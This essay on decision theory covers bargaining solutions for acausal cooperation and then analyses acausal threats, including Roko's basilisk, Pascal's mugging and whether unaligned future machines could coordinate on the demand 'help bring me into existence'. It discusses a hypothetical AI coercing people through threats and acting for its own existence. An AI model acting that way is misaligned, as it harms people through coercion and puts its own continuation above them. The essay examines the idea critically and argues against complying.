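| Pareto optimality | No other feasible outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off |
| Scale invariance | The units and zero point of a player's utility make no difference |
| Anonymity | Renaming or reordering the players makes no difference |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing outcomes that the players would not have chosen makes no difference |

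The last condition is the most controversial. Terje Lensberg found in 1988 that it can be replaced with the condition that if some players keep their shares and the others renegotiate, the others should end up with what they had before. Treutlein finds this replacement very appealing.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975. It takes account of each player's ideal payoff, *U*ᵢ, which is the most that she gets in any feasible outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which

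(*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) / (*U*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

is the same for every player, so that each gets the same fraction of the gain she could ideally have had. Instead of independence of irrelevant alternatives, it satisfies a monotonicity condition. If new options raise one player's ideal payoff and leave everyone else's unchanged, that player shouldn't end up with less. Its supporters consider it fairer because people with better prospects do better.

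Any efficient plan for Alice and Bob spends the same amount on Bob in each world. If the total is *y* units, Alice gets 15 − *y* and Bob gets 2√*y*. The Nash solution maximises (5 − *y*)(2√*y* − √10), which gives *y* ≈ 3.69. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice's ideal payoff is 15 and Bob's is about 7.63, so the most they could gain from a deal is 5 for Alice and about 4.47 for Bob. The solution is *y* ≈ 4.04, where each gets about 19 per cent of their maximum gain.

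| What they do | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Both follow the Nash solution | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Both follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| One follows each solution | 11.13 | 3.93 |

If they follow different solutions, it doesn't matter who follows which, and they waste almost nothing. Bob could have got only about 0.001 more without Alice getting less. Even a much worse mismatch loses them little. Suppose Alice follows the efficient plan that leaves Bob no better off than no deal, while Bob follows the one that leaves Alice no better off. They get 11.25 and 3.82, which is still better for both than no deal.

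The definition of an ideal payoff matters about as much as the choice of solution. A common version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores outcomes in which someone does worse than with no deal. In that version, Alice's ideal payoff is 12.5 and Bob's is 4.47. The solution gives them 11.30 and 3.85, which is almost the same as the Nash solution.

### When a mismatch is costly

For Alice and Bob, a plan slightly different from the best one is nearly as good, because their utilities add up and Bob's returns diminish smoothly. Civilisations A and B lose far more when each follows the plan that favours it. Their gifts are worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, so each unit they keep lowers their total utility by two.

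A mismatch can also leave someone worse off than she would be with no deal, even if both players accept the same solution. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two players chooses a pair of numbers that add up to 1, and each player's utility is the total of what the two choices give her. The disagreement point is 0 for both, and the Nash solution gives each player 1, but many combinations of choices produce that result. The first player might choose 2 for herself and −1 for the second, expecting the reverse from her partner. If the second chooses 0.5 for each, expecting the same in return, the first gets 2.5 and the second gets −0.5. Treutlein thinks such cases are rare, because both players would need to be able to trade utility at exactly the same constant rate. He adds that the symmetric choice of 0.5 each could be a focal point.

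Treutlein leaves open how much agents in general would lose by following different solutions. The loss depends partly on how much they have to gain from a compromise. In one of his models, half of all agents hold one value system and half hold another. With square-root returns to resources, the Nash solution makes both sides 41 per cent better off. With logarithmic returns and very large resources, the gain can be 93 per cent, and reaching a deal matters much more than how the agents divide the gains. If each side thinks that only a quarter of other agents hold the other values, the gains fall to 5 per cent with square-root returns and 30 per cent with logarithmic ones.

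### Would other worlds choose the Nash solution?

Treutlein considers the Nash solution a better candidate for a focal point than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Its conditions are simpler, especially with more than two players, and it emerges from several models of how people bargain. In a standard model based on Ariel Rubinstein's work, two players take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is some risk that the talks will break down. As that risk approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Multiplying the gains together is also so simple that Treutlein expects many civilisations to discover the Nash solution before other solutions.

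The simplicity of the conditions seems the strongest part of this case. Scale invariance and anonymity mean that the agents don't need to share units or a list of names, just as agents in the lever game could find the odd lever under any labelling. However, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has these properties. Choosing between it and the Nash solution depends on whether one prefers monotonicity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, and economists on Earth haven't settled that.

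The bargaining models give weaker support because agents in different worlds make no offers and have no talks that could break down. Treutlein can only hope that results about ordinary bargaining carry over. In these models, the less patient player also gets a worse deal, but it is unclear what patience would mean for agents who never exchange offers.

On early discovery, Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers about the Nash solution as about its rival. He concedes that this may be a historical accident, because Nash is more famous and published first. Economists on Earth read one another's work, so the thousands of papers about the Nash solution aren't independent discoveries and are weak evidence of what a separate civilisation would find.

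The Nash solution also requires agents to agree on who counts as a player. Suppose three players have a gain to share, and two of them have identical values. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution puts half of the gain towards the values that the pair share, while the Nash solution puts two-thirds towards them. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution gets this right, since two of the three players hold those values. But if agents in one world count civilisations as players and agents in another count individual citizens, they can all follow the Nash solution and still arrive at different plans. Treutlein's fuller model weights each value system by how common it is, so the agents need similar estimates of what others value.

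Even if the Nash solution is the most natural choice, an agent needs some reason to think that others will choose it too. Treutlein argues that if he looks for plausible conditions and finds these, similar agents will probably do the same. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility and lists a rigorous justification as an open problem.

Self-interest makes the inference less reliable. Alice gets more from the Nash solution and Bob gets more from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so each has a motive to be convinced by the arguments for the solution that favors them. Lukas Gloor warns about this in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group (MSR is an older name for ECL). He calls the mistake "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following.

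Gloor imagines people with popular values who decide to support only projects that most value systems favour. They justify this as keeping things simple, and they expect others to do the same. But simplicity appeals to them because it suits their values. People with unusual values would lose from the rule, so they lack that reason to adopt it. Similarly, if Alice chooses the Nash solution because it favours her, her choice is evidence that Bob will choose whatever favours him. An agent can avoid wrongly expecting others to follow its rule only by being honest with itself about why it prefers that rule, and people are often bad at that.

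### What counts as no deal

Two agents who follow the Nash solution will still reach different plans if they measure their gains from different disagreement points. In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what happens when talks fail. Agents in different worlds never hold talks, so deciding what "no deal" means is a second coordination problem.

If there is no agreement, the natural assumption is that everyone pursues their own values and ignores everyone else. In the threat game Nash proposed in 1953, each player instead begins by choosing what she will do if there is no agreement, knowing that her choice will affect the bargain. She may choose something that hurts both sides if it hurts the other side more.

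Treutlein illustrates this with a game in which both players get 3 if they pursue their own interests. The best equal deal gives them 4 each, which is also the Nash solution when the disagreement point is 3 each. But the second player has another option that leaves him with 2 and the first player with −3 at best. If he threatens to use it, the disagreement point becomes −3 and 2, and the Nash solution moves to 2.5 for the first player and 4.75 for the second, so the first player does worse than if both had pursued their own interests.

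Treutlein proves that an outcome reached from a threat point can still be a dependency equilibrium. But he doubts that threats should count in ECL, because nobody makes explicit threats and rational agents arguably should refuse to give in to coercion. Alice and Bob don't face this problem, since the worst either can do to the other is give nothing.

In 2022, a writer using the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, a bargaining solution designed to resist threats, so that players have less to gain from preparing to harm each other. Treutlein recommends it for further study. If it resists threats as intended, it removes one reason to disagree about the disagreement point, but it also gives agents another solution to choose from.

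Even without threats, a group may have reason to leave a compromise. Suppose three agents each get 3 when they act alone. Each of the first two could instead produce 2.5 for each member of the pair, or 2 for each of the three agents. The third can do almost nothing for the others. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the agent who contributes least gains the most. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by breaking away. This one is unstable because the first two would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other.

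Sometimes no compromise is both stable and better for everyone than acting alone. In another of Treutlein's examples, two agents get 5 each when everyone acts alone, and a third gets 15, largely because the other two's separate projects benefit him. A deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two can get 8 each by working together on a shared goal, which leaves the third with only 5. No feasible plan gives the pair 8 each and the third 15, so either the pair has a reason to break away or the third does worse than if nobody had cooperated.

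Treutlein takes this as a strong reason not to use "everyone acts alone" as the disagreement point. He suggests instead using what each agent could secure for itself if the others formed whatever groups they liked and made efficient deals that happened to be as bad as possible for that agent. Nobody makes threats in this scenario, and a Nash solution measured from that point is stable when utilities add up across worlds. But this point is much harder to calculate, and harder to think of, than everyone acting alone.

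Agents also have to decide whether to measure their gains before or after they learn which situation they are in. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a distant machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Two agents each have a button that sends some cake to themselves and a button that sends 20 per cent more to the other. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Suppose that the smaller amount is one cake, that a cake is worth 2 to an agent in her preferred flavour and 1 in the other, and that the agents think the two flavours equally likely. If they agree to send all the cake to whichever of them prefers the flavour that the machine makes, each expects a utility of 2.2, compared with 1.5 if they always keep their own cake. But if the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under this plan, and she would have got 1 by keeping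 her own cake.

Oesterheld thinks agents in different worlds should commit to the plan before finding out whether it favours them. Gloor is sceptical that they could rely on such commitments. Most people have some idea whether an agreement is likely to favour them, and those who expect to win will be keener to commit than those who expect to lose. Once their willingness to commit differs, their decisions are no longer evidence about one another.

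### When ideas of fairness differ

Agents who fail to agree on a fair division may still be able to cooperate. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky considers a game in which a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who follows CDT accepts even $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this will offer no more.

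Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If she accepts everything, she invites low offers. If she rejects everything below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that her fair share is $4.99. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept some unfair offers at random. If *q* is an offer below $5, she accepts it with probability

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

For an offer of $4, this is just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if she accepted, so his expected payoff is just under the $5 he would get from a fair offer.

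| Offer | Chance that she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The proposer can't gain by making a low offer, but he loses very little if he makes one. The responder deliberately keeps this loss small because a low offer "could be an honest mistake", as Yudkowsky says in a passage that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes. Real people punish low offers more harshly. In one experiment, responders accepted $4 in 79 per cent of cases and $2 in only 27 per cent, so a proposer who offered $2 could expect just $2.16.

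The proposer can protect himself in a similar way. If he knows that the responder will reject anything below $9, he can offer $9 no more than 55 per cent of the time. She then expects at most $4.95 and would have done better to ask for $5.

Yudkowsky applies the same principle to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose I think it fair for each of us to get 12, while you think I should get 11 and you should get 13. With no deal, we would get 8 each. I shouldn't accept your proposal, because that would reward you for a view of fairness that favours you. But I can accept 10 for me and 11 for you. We both do better than with no deal, and you do worse than if you had agreed with me. *Cooperative Oracles* develops a formal version for any number of players, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes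 where it doesn't feel exploited.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each player gets what the other thinks is fair for them, so I get 11 and you get 12. Neither of us can gain by exaggerating, because we don't set our own shares. But another commenter objected that I could also cut your share without losing anything myself, so a little spite or error could ruin the deal. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by wasting a little more. Some waste may be unavoidable, since Armstrong had already proved that no efficient bargaining rule can remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences.

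According to Yudkowsky, such a rule gives fairness "a very Schelling Point-like status", because nobody gains by claiming more than others consider fair. But both players need an idea of what is fair before they can use the rule, and he deliberately leaves open where that idea comes from. The rule can keep agents close to a focal point they already share, and it limits the damage when their views of fairness differ slightly.

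Agents in different worlds would also find the rule hard to apply, because they never receive an offer they could reject. An agent would instead have to predict how fairly the other will treat it and hold back its own help accordingly. This prediction takes the kind of detailed modelling that acausal trade requires. Agents who rely only on similarity, as in ECL, can do little more than give what they themselves consider fair.

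Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the harm from disagreement without resolving it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players will play that leaves none of them worse off, however the original game would have turned out. For example, two rivals who would fight whenever their demands clashed might agree to replace the fight with a harmless contest that the same side would win. They could do this without agreeing on what either deserves.

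The difficulty is making conflict less harmful without encouraging it. If a rejected offer in the ultimatum game left each player with $1 instead of nothing, a proposer who offered $4 would expect about $5.16, and low offers would become profitable. To remove the incentive, the responder would have to accept a $4 offer less than 80 per cent of the time. If several safe improvements benefit the players to different degrees, the players also need a way to choose the same one.

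## Why it is unclear which acausal threats matter

The target of an acausal threat faces many possible threateners with incompatible demands, so she has to work out whether any of their threats gives her a reason to act differently.

### Where the idea came from

Acausal threats became widely known through a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on Less Wrong, a community blog about rationality. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, he argued that a future artificial intelligence, even a benevolent one, would have an incentive to punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped create it. He meant this as a reason not to build such a system. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put a person at risk.

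Most commenters on the post rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, replied angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. One of his reasons was that the idea was giving someone nightmares. The ban drew far more attention to the argument, and other websites took it as a sign that people on Less Wrong believed it.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought the argument was right, but had worried that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. In 2014 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way Roko described.

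### What a threat needs

An example with two agents who live at different times shows how an acausal threat is supposed to work. The later agent's program does something the earlier agent likes if she left it a large sum of money, and something she dislikes if she didn't. The earlier agent knows the program exactly, so she knows what it will do before it runs. The later agent can't change the past, but knowing its program seems to give the earlier agent a reason to leave the money.

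If the later agent followed CDT, the threat would fail, because punishing her afterwards would use resources and cause nothing useful, and she could see this by reading the program. The threat might succeed if the later agent treated its own decision as correlated with hers, as agents do when they cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

The earlier agent in this example knows far more than any real target would. For an acausal threat to work, there must be:

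- a threatener that could exist and could harm the target or copies of her;
- a target who can conceive of the threatener in enough detail to predict what it would do;
- a demand that she can infer without receiving a message;
- a reason for the threatener to carry out the threat if she refuses.

Nobody has the source code of a distant or future mind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for acausal blackmail even if they tried.

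The threatener's reason for carrying out the threat is also doubtful. It gains if the target complies, but if she refuses, harming her only leaves it worse off. It does best if it bluffs and she believes it. Yudkowsky compares such a bluff to defecting against a partner who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. The target would need very detailed knowledge of the threatener to rule out a bluff. She has no reason to seek that knowledge, since it would mainly give the threatener a motive to harm her.

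### Many gods

The most common reply to acausal threats comes from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible benefits of believing are so vast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* calls this a pragmatic argument because it supports belief by appealing to its benefits rather than to evidence.

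The many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager is that other gods are possible and may want different things. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Some possible gods even want the opposite of what Pascal's God wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a "perverse master" (Martin 1983), who punishes people who wager on him and rewards those who don't.

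Some defenders of Pascal's wager answer that it might still be rational to believe in one god when there are several to choose from. But an infinite reward could also come from something that doesn't require belief, such as a machine that gives everyone endless pleasure. With acausal threats, rival threateners weaken the case for complying only if their demands differ. If every possible threatener made the same demand, having more of them would strengthen the case.

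The objection applies to acausal threats because the target doesn't know who is threatening her, what they demand, or whether they would carry out the threat.

An agent facing an acausal threat doesn't know who is threatening her, because any threatener she can imagine may have a rival with different values. Sceptics make the same point about possible trading partners. A universe large enough to contain the threatener is also large enough to contain its rival, and she has observed nothing that would help her judge which is more likely to have made copies of her.

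Even if she knew which threatener to take seriously, she might not know what it wanted her to do. Suppose it wants her world to contain more of something. Because her actions have long chains of consequences, she may be unable to tell whether doing A or refraining from A would eventually produce more of it, so the same threatener could demand either one.

She also doesn't know whether the threatener would carry out the threat. One threatener might punish refusal, another might be bluffing, and a third might punish people who give in to threats, to discourage others from making threats.

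An agent who doesn't know who is threatening her or what they want spreads her probability over many demands, some of which contradict each other. If she is also unsure whether they would follow through, she assigns a lower probability to every punishment, whatever the demand.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's wager involves infinite rewards, so one can reject it by rejecting infinite values. In 2007, Yudkowsky devised a version without infinite values, called Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his original formulation, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

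Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger could and would keep any such promise is one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected 100 happy days in return for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

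The difference between a threat and a promise matters for some solutions. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that a commitment to ignore all blackmail would deal with the threat but not with Bostrom's promise. The many-gods objection, if it works, applies to both.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue and defends a "many muggers" reply. A stranger tells Pascal that one of the other people in the alley might give him the same enormous reward for keeping his wallet. This is very unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

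Hiller and Hasan trace the mugger's success to salience. Pascal includes the remote possibility the mugger describes in his calculations, but not the equally remote possibilities that favor refusing him. Salience can help people coordinate, but it misleads Pascal here because drawing attention to a possibility doesn't make it more likely.

This reply doesn't mean that people can ignore small risks in general. If Pascal fears that the mugger will hit him, he can reduce the chance by stepping away, which carries no matching risk. Small possibilities cancel out only when the alternative carries similar ones. Hiller and Hasan accept that Pascal should perhaps take the offer if the possibilities don't balance. Yudkowsky said in 2007 that rival possibilities don't solve the mugging, though he had no satisfactory solution.

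An acausal threat has even less to support it than the mugger's promise. The mugger at least makes his promise in person, though Hiller and Hasan think even this counts for little, because someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. An acausal threatener has told its target nothing, so everything she believes about the threatener comes from her own reasoning or from other people who are no better informed.

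### When complying would be worthwhile

A simple test shows how much the rivals matter. Suppose the target is considering a demand *i*. Let *p* be the chance that someone will punish her for refusing, and *r* the chance that someone will punish her for complying. Let *H* be the harm from either punishment, and *C* what she gives up by complying.

If she refuses, her expected loss is *pH*. If she complies, it is *C* + *rH*. Threats that have nothing to do with *i* add the same amount to both, so she can leave them out. She should comply only if

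(*p* − *r*)*H* > *C*.

Suppose *H* = 1,000, *C* = 5, and *p* = 0.001 for each of many demands. These figures make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real danger. The target would get this *p* if she gave a one-in-ten chance to each of three things: that a threatener exists and could harm her, that it demands *i*, and that it would carry out the threat.

She then expects to lose 1 by refusing *i* and at least 5 by complying, so she should refuse. The same is true of every other demand on her list. Trying to meet them all doesn't help either. With a hundred compatible demands, she would lose at least 500 to avoid an expected loss of 100, and if some of the demands contradict each other, she can't meet them all.

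This result doesn't require rival threats to cancel exactly. Complying is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than *C*/*H*, which is 0.005 here:

| Chance of punishment for refusing, *p* | Chance of punishment for complying, *r* | Expected harm avoided by complying | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 3 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | Yes |

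When *p* is 0.001, the target should refuse even if nobody would punish her for complying, so she doesn't need the many-gods objection. When *p* is 0.2, she does need it, but *r* only has to be close to *p*. The case for refusing fails if *p* is large and *r* is well below it.

The baseline result assumes that threateners make different demands, so it can also fail if several make the same one. If six of them did, *p* for that demand would be about 0.006, and complying would be worthwhile unless *r* were at least 0.001.

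The larger the harm, the closer *r* must be to *p* for refusing to make sense. If *H* were a million and everything else stayed the same, complying would be worthwhile once *p* exceeded *r* by more than 0.000005. With *p* at 0.001, refusing would make sense only if *r* were at least 0.000995. In Bostrom's mugging, *r* is the chance that Pascal gets the same reward by keeping his wallet, and it has to be at least 99 per cent of *p*.

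Small probabilities therefore justify refusing only if they shrink as the harm grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal chooses odds that fall as the promised reward rises, so that his expected gain never exceeds a millionth of a day of bliss. The mugger then adds a vast number of colleagues who silently make the same promise. When Pascal lowers his odds again, the mugger complains that Pascal is choosing whatever numbers let him keep his wallet. Pascal has no good answer until the stranger points out the opposing possibilities.

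### Rival threats may not be equally likely

Critics of the many-gods objection say it treats rival threats as equally likely without showing that they are. Pascal's God has scriptures and followers, and the perverse master has neither. Someone who worries about acausal threats might similarly argue that we know a little about what powerful agents would want. For example, an agent can achieve most goals more easily if it exists, so threateners might favour some kinds of demand over their opposites.

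*Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025) discusses this difficulty for claims about the far future. Thorstad calls answering one far-fetched scenario with another "the naming game" and thinks nobody can win it. He imagines, for example, a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he might give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The right response to such a scenario is to argue that it is implausible, not to invent a cheerful one to offset it. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose work the post criticises, objects that scenarios like this are far less credible than the claims they are supposed to cancel.

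Both think the comparison depends on how likely each claim is. Inventing a perverse master for every threat is therefore not enough to defend the many-gods objection. A defender also has to argue that *r* is close to *p*, or that *p* is small.

Thorstad argues that most strong claims about the future must be very unlikely, because they compete with countless others and can't all be true. This applies only partly to acausal threats, since all the threateners might exist in a large enough universe. But if each threatener makes one demand, the shares making each demand still can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so with a thousand possible demands the average share is at most 0.1 per cent. Anyone who thinks that one demand is much more common than that needs evidence, and there are no observations of threateners to provide it.

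However, having no reason to think one god more likely than the other doesn't show that *p* and *r* are equal. Hiller and Hasan make the weaker claim that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other. This seems sufficient for a moderate harm, because *p* and *r* can differ quite a lot before complying becomes worthwhile. If the harm is enormous, even a tiny difference would matter, so the case for refusing depends on the judgement that nobody could have good grounds for believing in such a difference.

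### Why a hidden demand is no use to a threatener

The target can use the test to decide whether to comply, but not to work out how much danger she is in. In the example with a hundred demands, she faces an expected harm of 100 if she refuses them all. The many-gods objection therefore doesn't reassure some people who worry about acausal threats. It shows that no particular act of compliance would help, but it seems to add threateners without removing any. Some also fear that understanding how such threats work is enough to make a person a target.

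The answer is that the example takes *p* as given, whereas a threatener has to decide whether a threat is worth making. Suppose it gains *G* if the target does what it wants, and carrying out the threat costs it *K*. Let *a* be the chance that she would do what it wants without any threat, and *b* the chance that she would do it under threat. The threat pays only if

(*b* − *a*)*G* > (1 − *b*)*K*.

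The left side is what the threatener expects to gain from the change in her behaviour, and the right side is what it expects to lose by punishing her if she refuses.

Suppose *G* is 100, *K* is 10, and there is a 1 per cent chance that she would do what the threatener wants without being threatened. The threat is worth making only if it raises that chance above 10 per cent. If she can't infer the demand, the chance stays at 1 per cent and the threatener loses an expected 9.9 on punishment, so it does better by making no threat.

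A person who knows only that acausal threats are conceivable is in this position. She may be able to imagine every kind of demand, but that doesn't make her more likely to comply with any particular one, so her understanding of the general idea gives a threatener no reason to single her out. In the example, *p* should be far lower for demands she can't infer, and adding more of them doesn't increase the danger in the way the example suggested.

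This answer assumes the threatener cares about results. An agent might also harm people for no purpose, but that wouldn't be a threat. If the harm doesn't depend on what the target does, it adds the same amount to both sides of her test, so it gives her no reason to act differently.

The argument is informal. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has shown that agents who cooperate acausally would give in to blackmail, and nobody has worked out a formal theory of how they would avoid it. The argument also applies only to demands that the target can't infer. If one demand stood out enough that she and the threatener would both think of it, *b* could be higher than *a*. For this reason, some people have suggested that a focal point could make one threat matter more than the rest.

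## Whether a focal point can single out one threat

Some users of Less Wrong think Roko's basilisk is more of a focal point than its rivals, because far more people have thought about it, and that this makes it more likely to matter. They made the argument in forum comments, usually in a sentence or two, and nobody seems to have published a fuller version. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. A threat is worth making only if the target can work out what it demands.
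2. Without a message, a target can work out only demands that stand out.
3. Threateners will therefore converge on the demand that stands out most.
4. That demand is then much more likely than its rivals to have a real threat behind it.
5. The target should therefore take that threat seriously, even if she ignores the others.

If a focal point can single out one threat, it answers the many-gods objection. A target who can imagine a thousand demands has no reason to obey any of them, but she might have a reason to obey the only one that she and a threatener would both think of.

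### Working out the demand

Ordinary coercion also depends on the target knowing what the coercer wants. A speaker in War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion of Schelling, says that you can't coerce an enemy who doesn't know what you're asking for. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* quotes Schelling on the trouble Western diplomats had warning Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, who may not have understood them. Schelling writes that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, and that probably nobody will make it.

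A target might be able to infer a demand that doesn't stand out, because sometimes the situation reveals it. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages from the book, includes the case of a driver who blocks a road with his car. An oncoming driver needs no message, since he can see that he has to stop or crash. An acausal target can't see such an obstacle, but she might reason from what a threatener would probably want. Almost any agent with goals needs to exist to pursue them, so "help bring me into existence" seems easy to infer even if nobody has written about it.

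People who find this convincing compare it to chess. A beginner can't predict the moves of a program that plays far better than any human, but she can expect it to value a queen above a pawn. Critics answer that she knows the rules of chess and can look at millions of games, while nobody has watched agents trade or make threats across worlds. The critics seem right that we can't predict the details of a demand, but their objection doesn't show that we know nothing about what such agents would want.

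The bigger difficulty is that "help bring me into existence" is a different demand from each threatener, because "me" refers to a different agent each time, just as "my favourite" meant boxing to one member of the couple and ballet to the other. A target who wanted to obey would have to know which possible agent to help, and helping one might prevent another from existing.

Some people reply that two nearly identical agents would regard each other as the same agent, so the target would only need to help an agent of roughly the right kind. But if she can only decide which of two nearly identical agents will exist, neither would gain much by threatening her. A threatener might care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a vast region of space, but then the agent that loses the same chance would care just as much and have the same reason to threaten her.

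A demand may also need an amount. Roko's original post, as quoted on the Alignment Forum, imagined a machine that punished people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all of their disposable income to reducing them. A target can easily think of "all", but a threatener that would do best by asking for 3 per cent has a harder task, because the target has no reason to choose 3 per cent over 2 or 4.

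The easiest demands to infer may therefore require the greatest sacrifice. In the earlier test, the target loses 1,000 if punished and 5 if she complies, so she should comply only if *p*, her chance of being punished for refusing, exceeds *r*, her chance of being punished for complying, by more than 0.005. If she would lose 50 by meeting the demand that stands out, *p* must exceed *r* by more than 0.05.

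### Why threateners might not converge

In Schelling's matching game, players can converge on heads because they don't care whether they match on heads or tails, but threateners care which demand the target obeys. An agent that wants gold statues gains nothing by demanding silver ones, even if every target would think of silver first. A threatener can use salience to judge whether a target is likely to think of its demand, but salience gives it no reason to make another agent's demand instead.

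A threatener will probably make no threat if its demand is too obscure for the target to infer. The focal threat then makes up a larger share of the remaining threats, but it is no more likely than before. Suppose there are 100 possible threateners, each with a different demand and a 0.001 chance of punishing the target for refusing. If 99 of them give up because she can't guess their demands, the focal demand's share of the threats rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. But the chance of punishment for refusing it is still 0.001, so she expects to lose 1 by refusing and at least 5 by complying. Her total expected harm has also fallen from 100 to 1.

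A demand can therefore be much more likely than any rival demand and still not be worth obeying. Salience could make it worth obeying only by raising *p* itself. This could happen if the same demand suited many threateners, or if a threatener became more willing to make and carry out its threat because targets could infer what it wanted.

Critics on the forum object that what stands out to people has almost no effect on which agents come to exist, because that depends on how makers build future minds or how life evolves elsewhere. A worried user replied that a thought experiment's fame might still affect what those agents choose to do, since an agent that wanted something from people might begin with a demand they had already heard of.

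The reply is reasonable for a machine that people on Earth might build. Such a machine could read what people have written, and today's language models already share some of our sense of what stands out. The reply is much weaker for agents in other worlds. Roko's basilisk is well known partly because Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on one English-language website, and an agent in a world without that website has no reason to think of it. Outsiders may find a demand that is famous in one culture as hard to guess as a meeting place like the information booth at Grand Central Station.

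Fame also makes a demand easier to infer without making people more willing to obey it. Most people who discussed Roko's argument on Less Wrong rejected it. If a threatener could learn that the demand was famous, it could presumably learn about this rejection too.

The same worried user suggested that a person might have a special reason to respond to a threat because she heard of it first. This confuses two kinds of salience. The first threat she hears of has primary salience for her, like the restaurant where the Parisian usually has lunch. A threatener can use this only if it knows which threat she heard of first. As with Pascal's mugger, a possibility doesn't become more likely because someone has drawn her attention to it.

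### Could threateners form a coalition?

Threateners with different goals could still make the same demand if they agreed to act together. Some people on the forum expect future machines that don't share human values to do this. These machines would all want to exist, so they might support a general demand for help creating machines of their kind, with each accepting that another machine might benefit instead. On this view, the target can treat them as a single threatener.

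But machines that lack human values may have goals that differ from one another as much as they differ from ours. They all want to exist and acquire resources, but this makes them competitors, since they want the same matter and energy for different purposes. Some might care about the welfare of all beings and oppose the threat altogether.

A coalition may be possible, since agents with different values can sometimes cooperate without contact, as in ECL. But its members would have to settle who belongs to it, what it demands, and how to divide the gains and the burden of punishing people. Each question has many possible answers. The argument was supposed to use one focal point to explain how threateners choose the same demand, but a coalition would need several more before it could make any demand.

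Members of a coalition may also gain less from a joint threat than from threats of their own. Suppose a machine of the general kind is 90 per cent likely to exist anyway, and the target's help would raise this to 91 per cent. If a member expects to be that machine in only one of every hundred cases where one exists, the help raises its own chance of existing by only about 0.01 of a percentage point. Helping that member in particular could raise its chance by up to a hundred times as much. Each member therefore has a reason to prefer its own demand, and if enough of them act on it, the target again faces many separate demands.

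### Opponents can find the same demand

A demand that stands out to threateners and targets will also stand out to agents who want to punish compliance, such as rivals that would lose if the threatener got its way, or agents that want to discourage threats in general. If the demand is focal, these opponents don't have to guess which acts of compliance to punish, as they would if it were obscure.

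Schelling explains how a penalty for giving in to blackmail can protect a potential victim. If the penalty is severe and certain enough, she does better by refusing, so the blackmailer has no reason to threaten her. Schelling reports an unofficial account that the US Treasury used this effect during the Korean War. When it froze Chinese Communist assets, it reportedly also froze some assets it knew belonged to other people, so that nobody could extort money from the owners by threatening their relatives in China.

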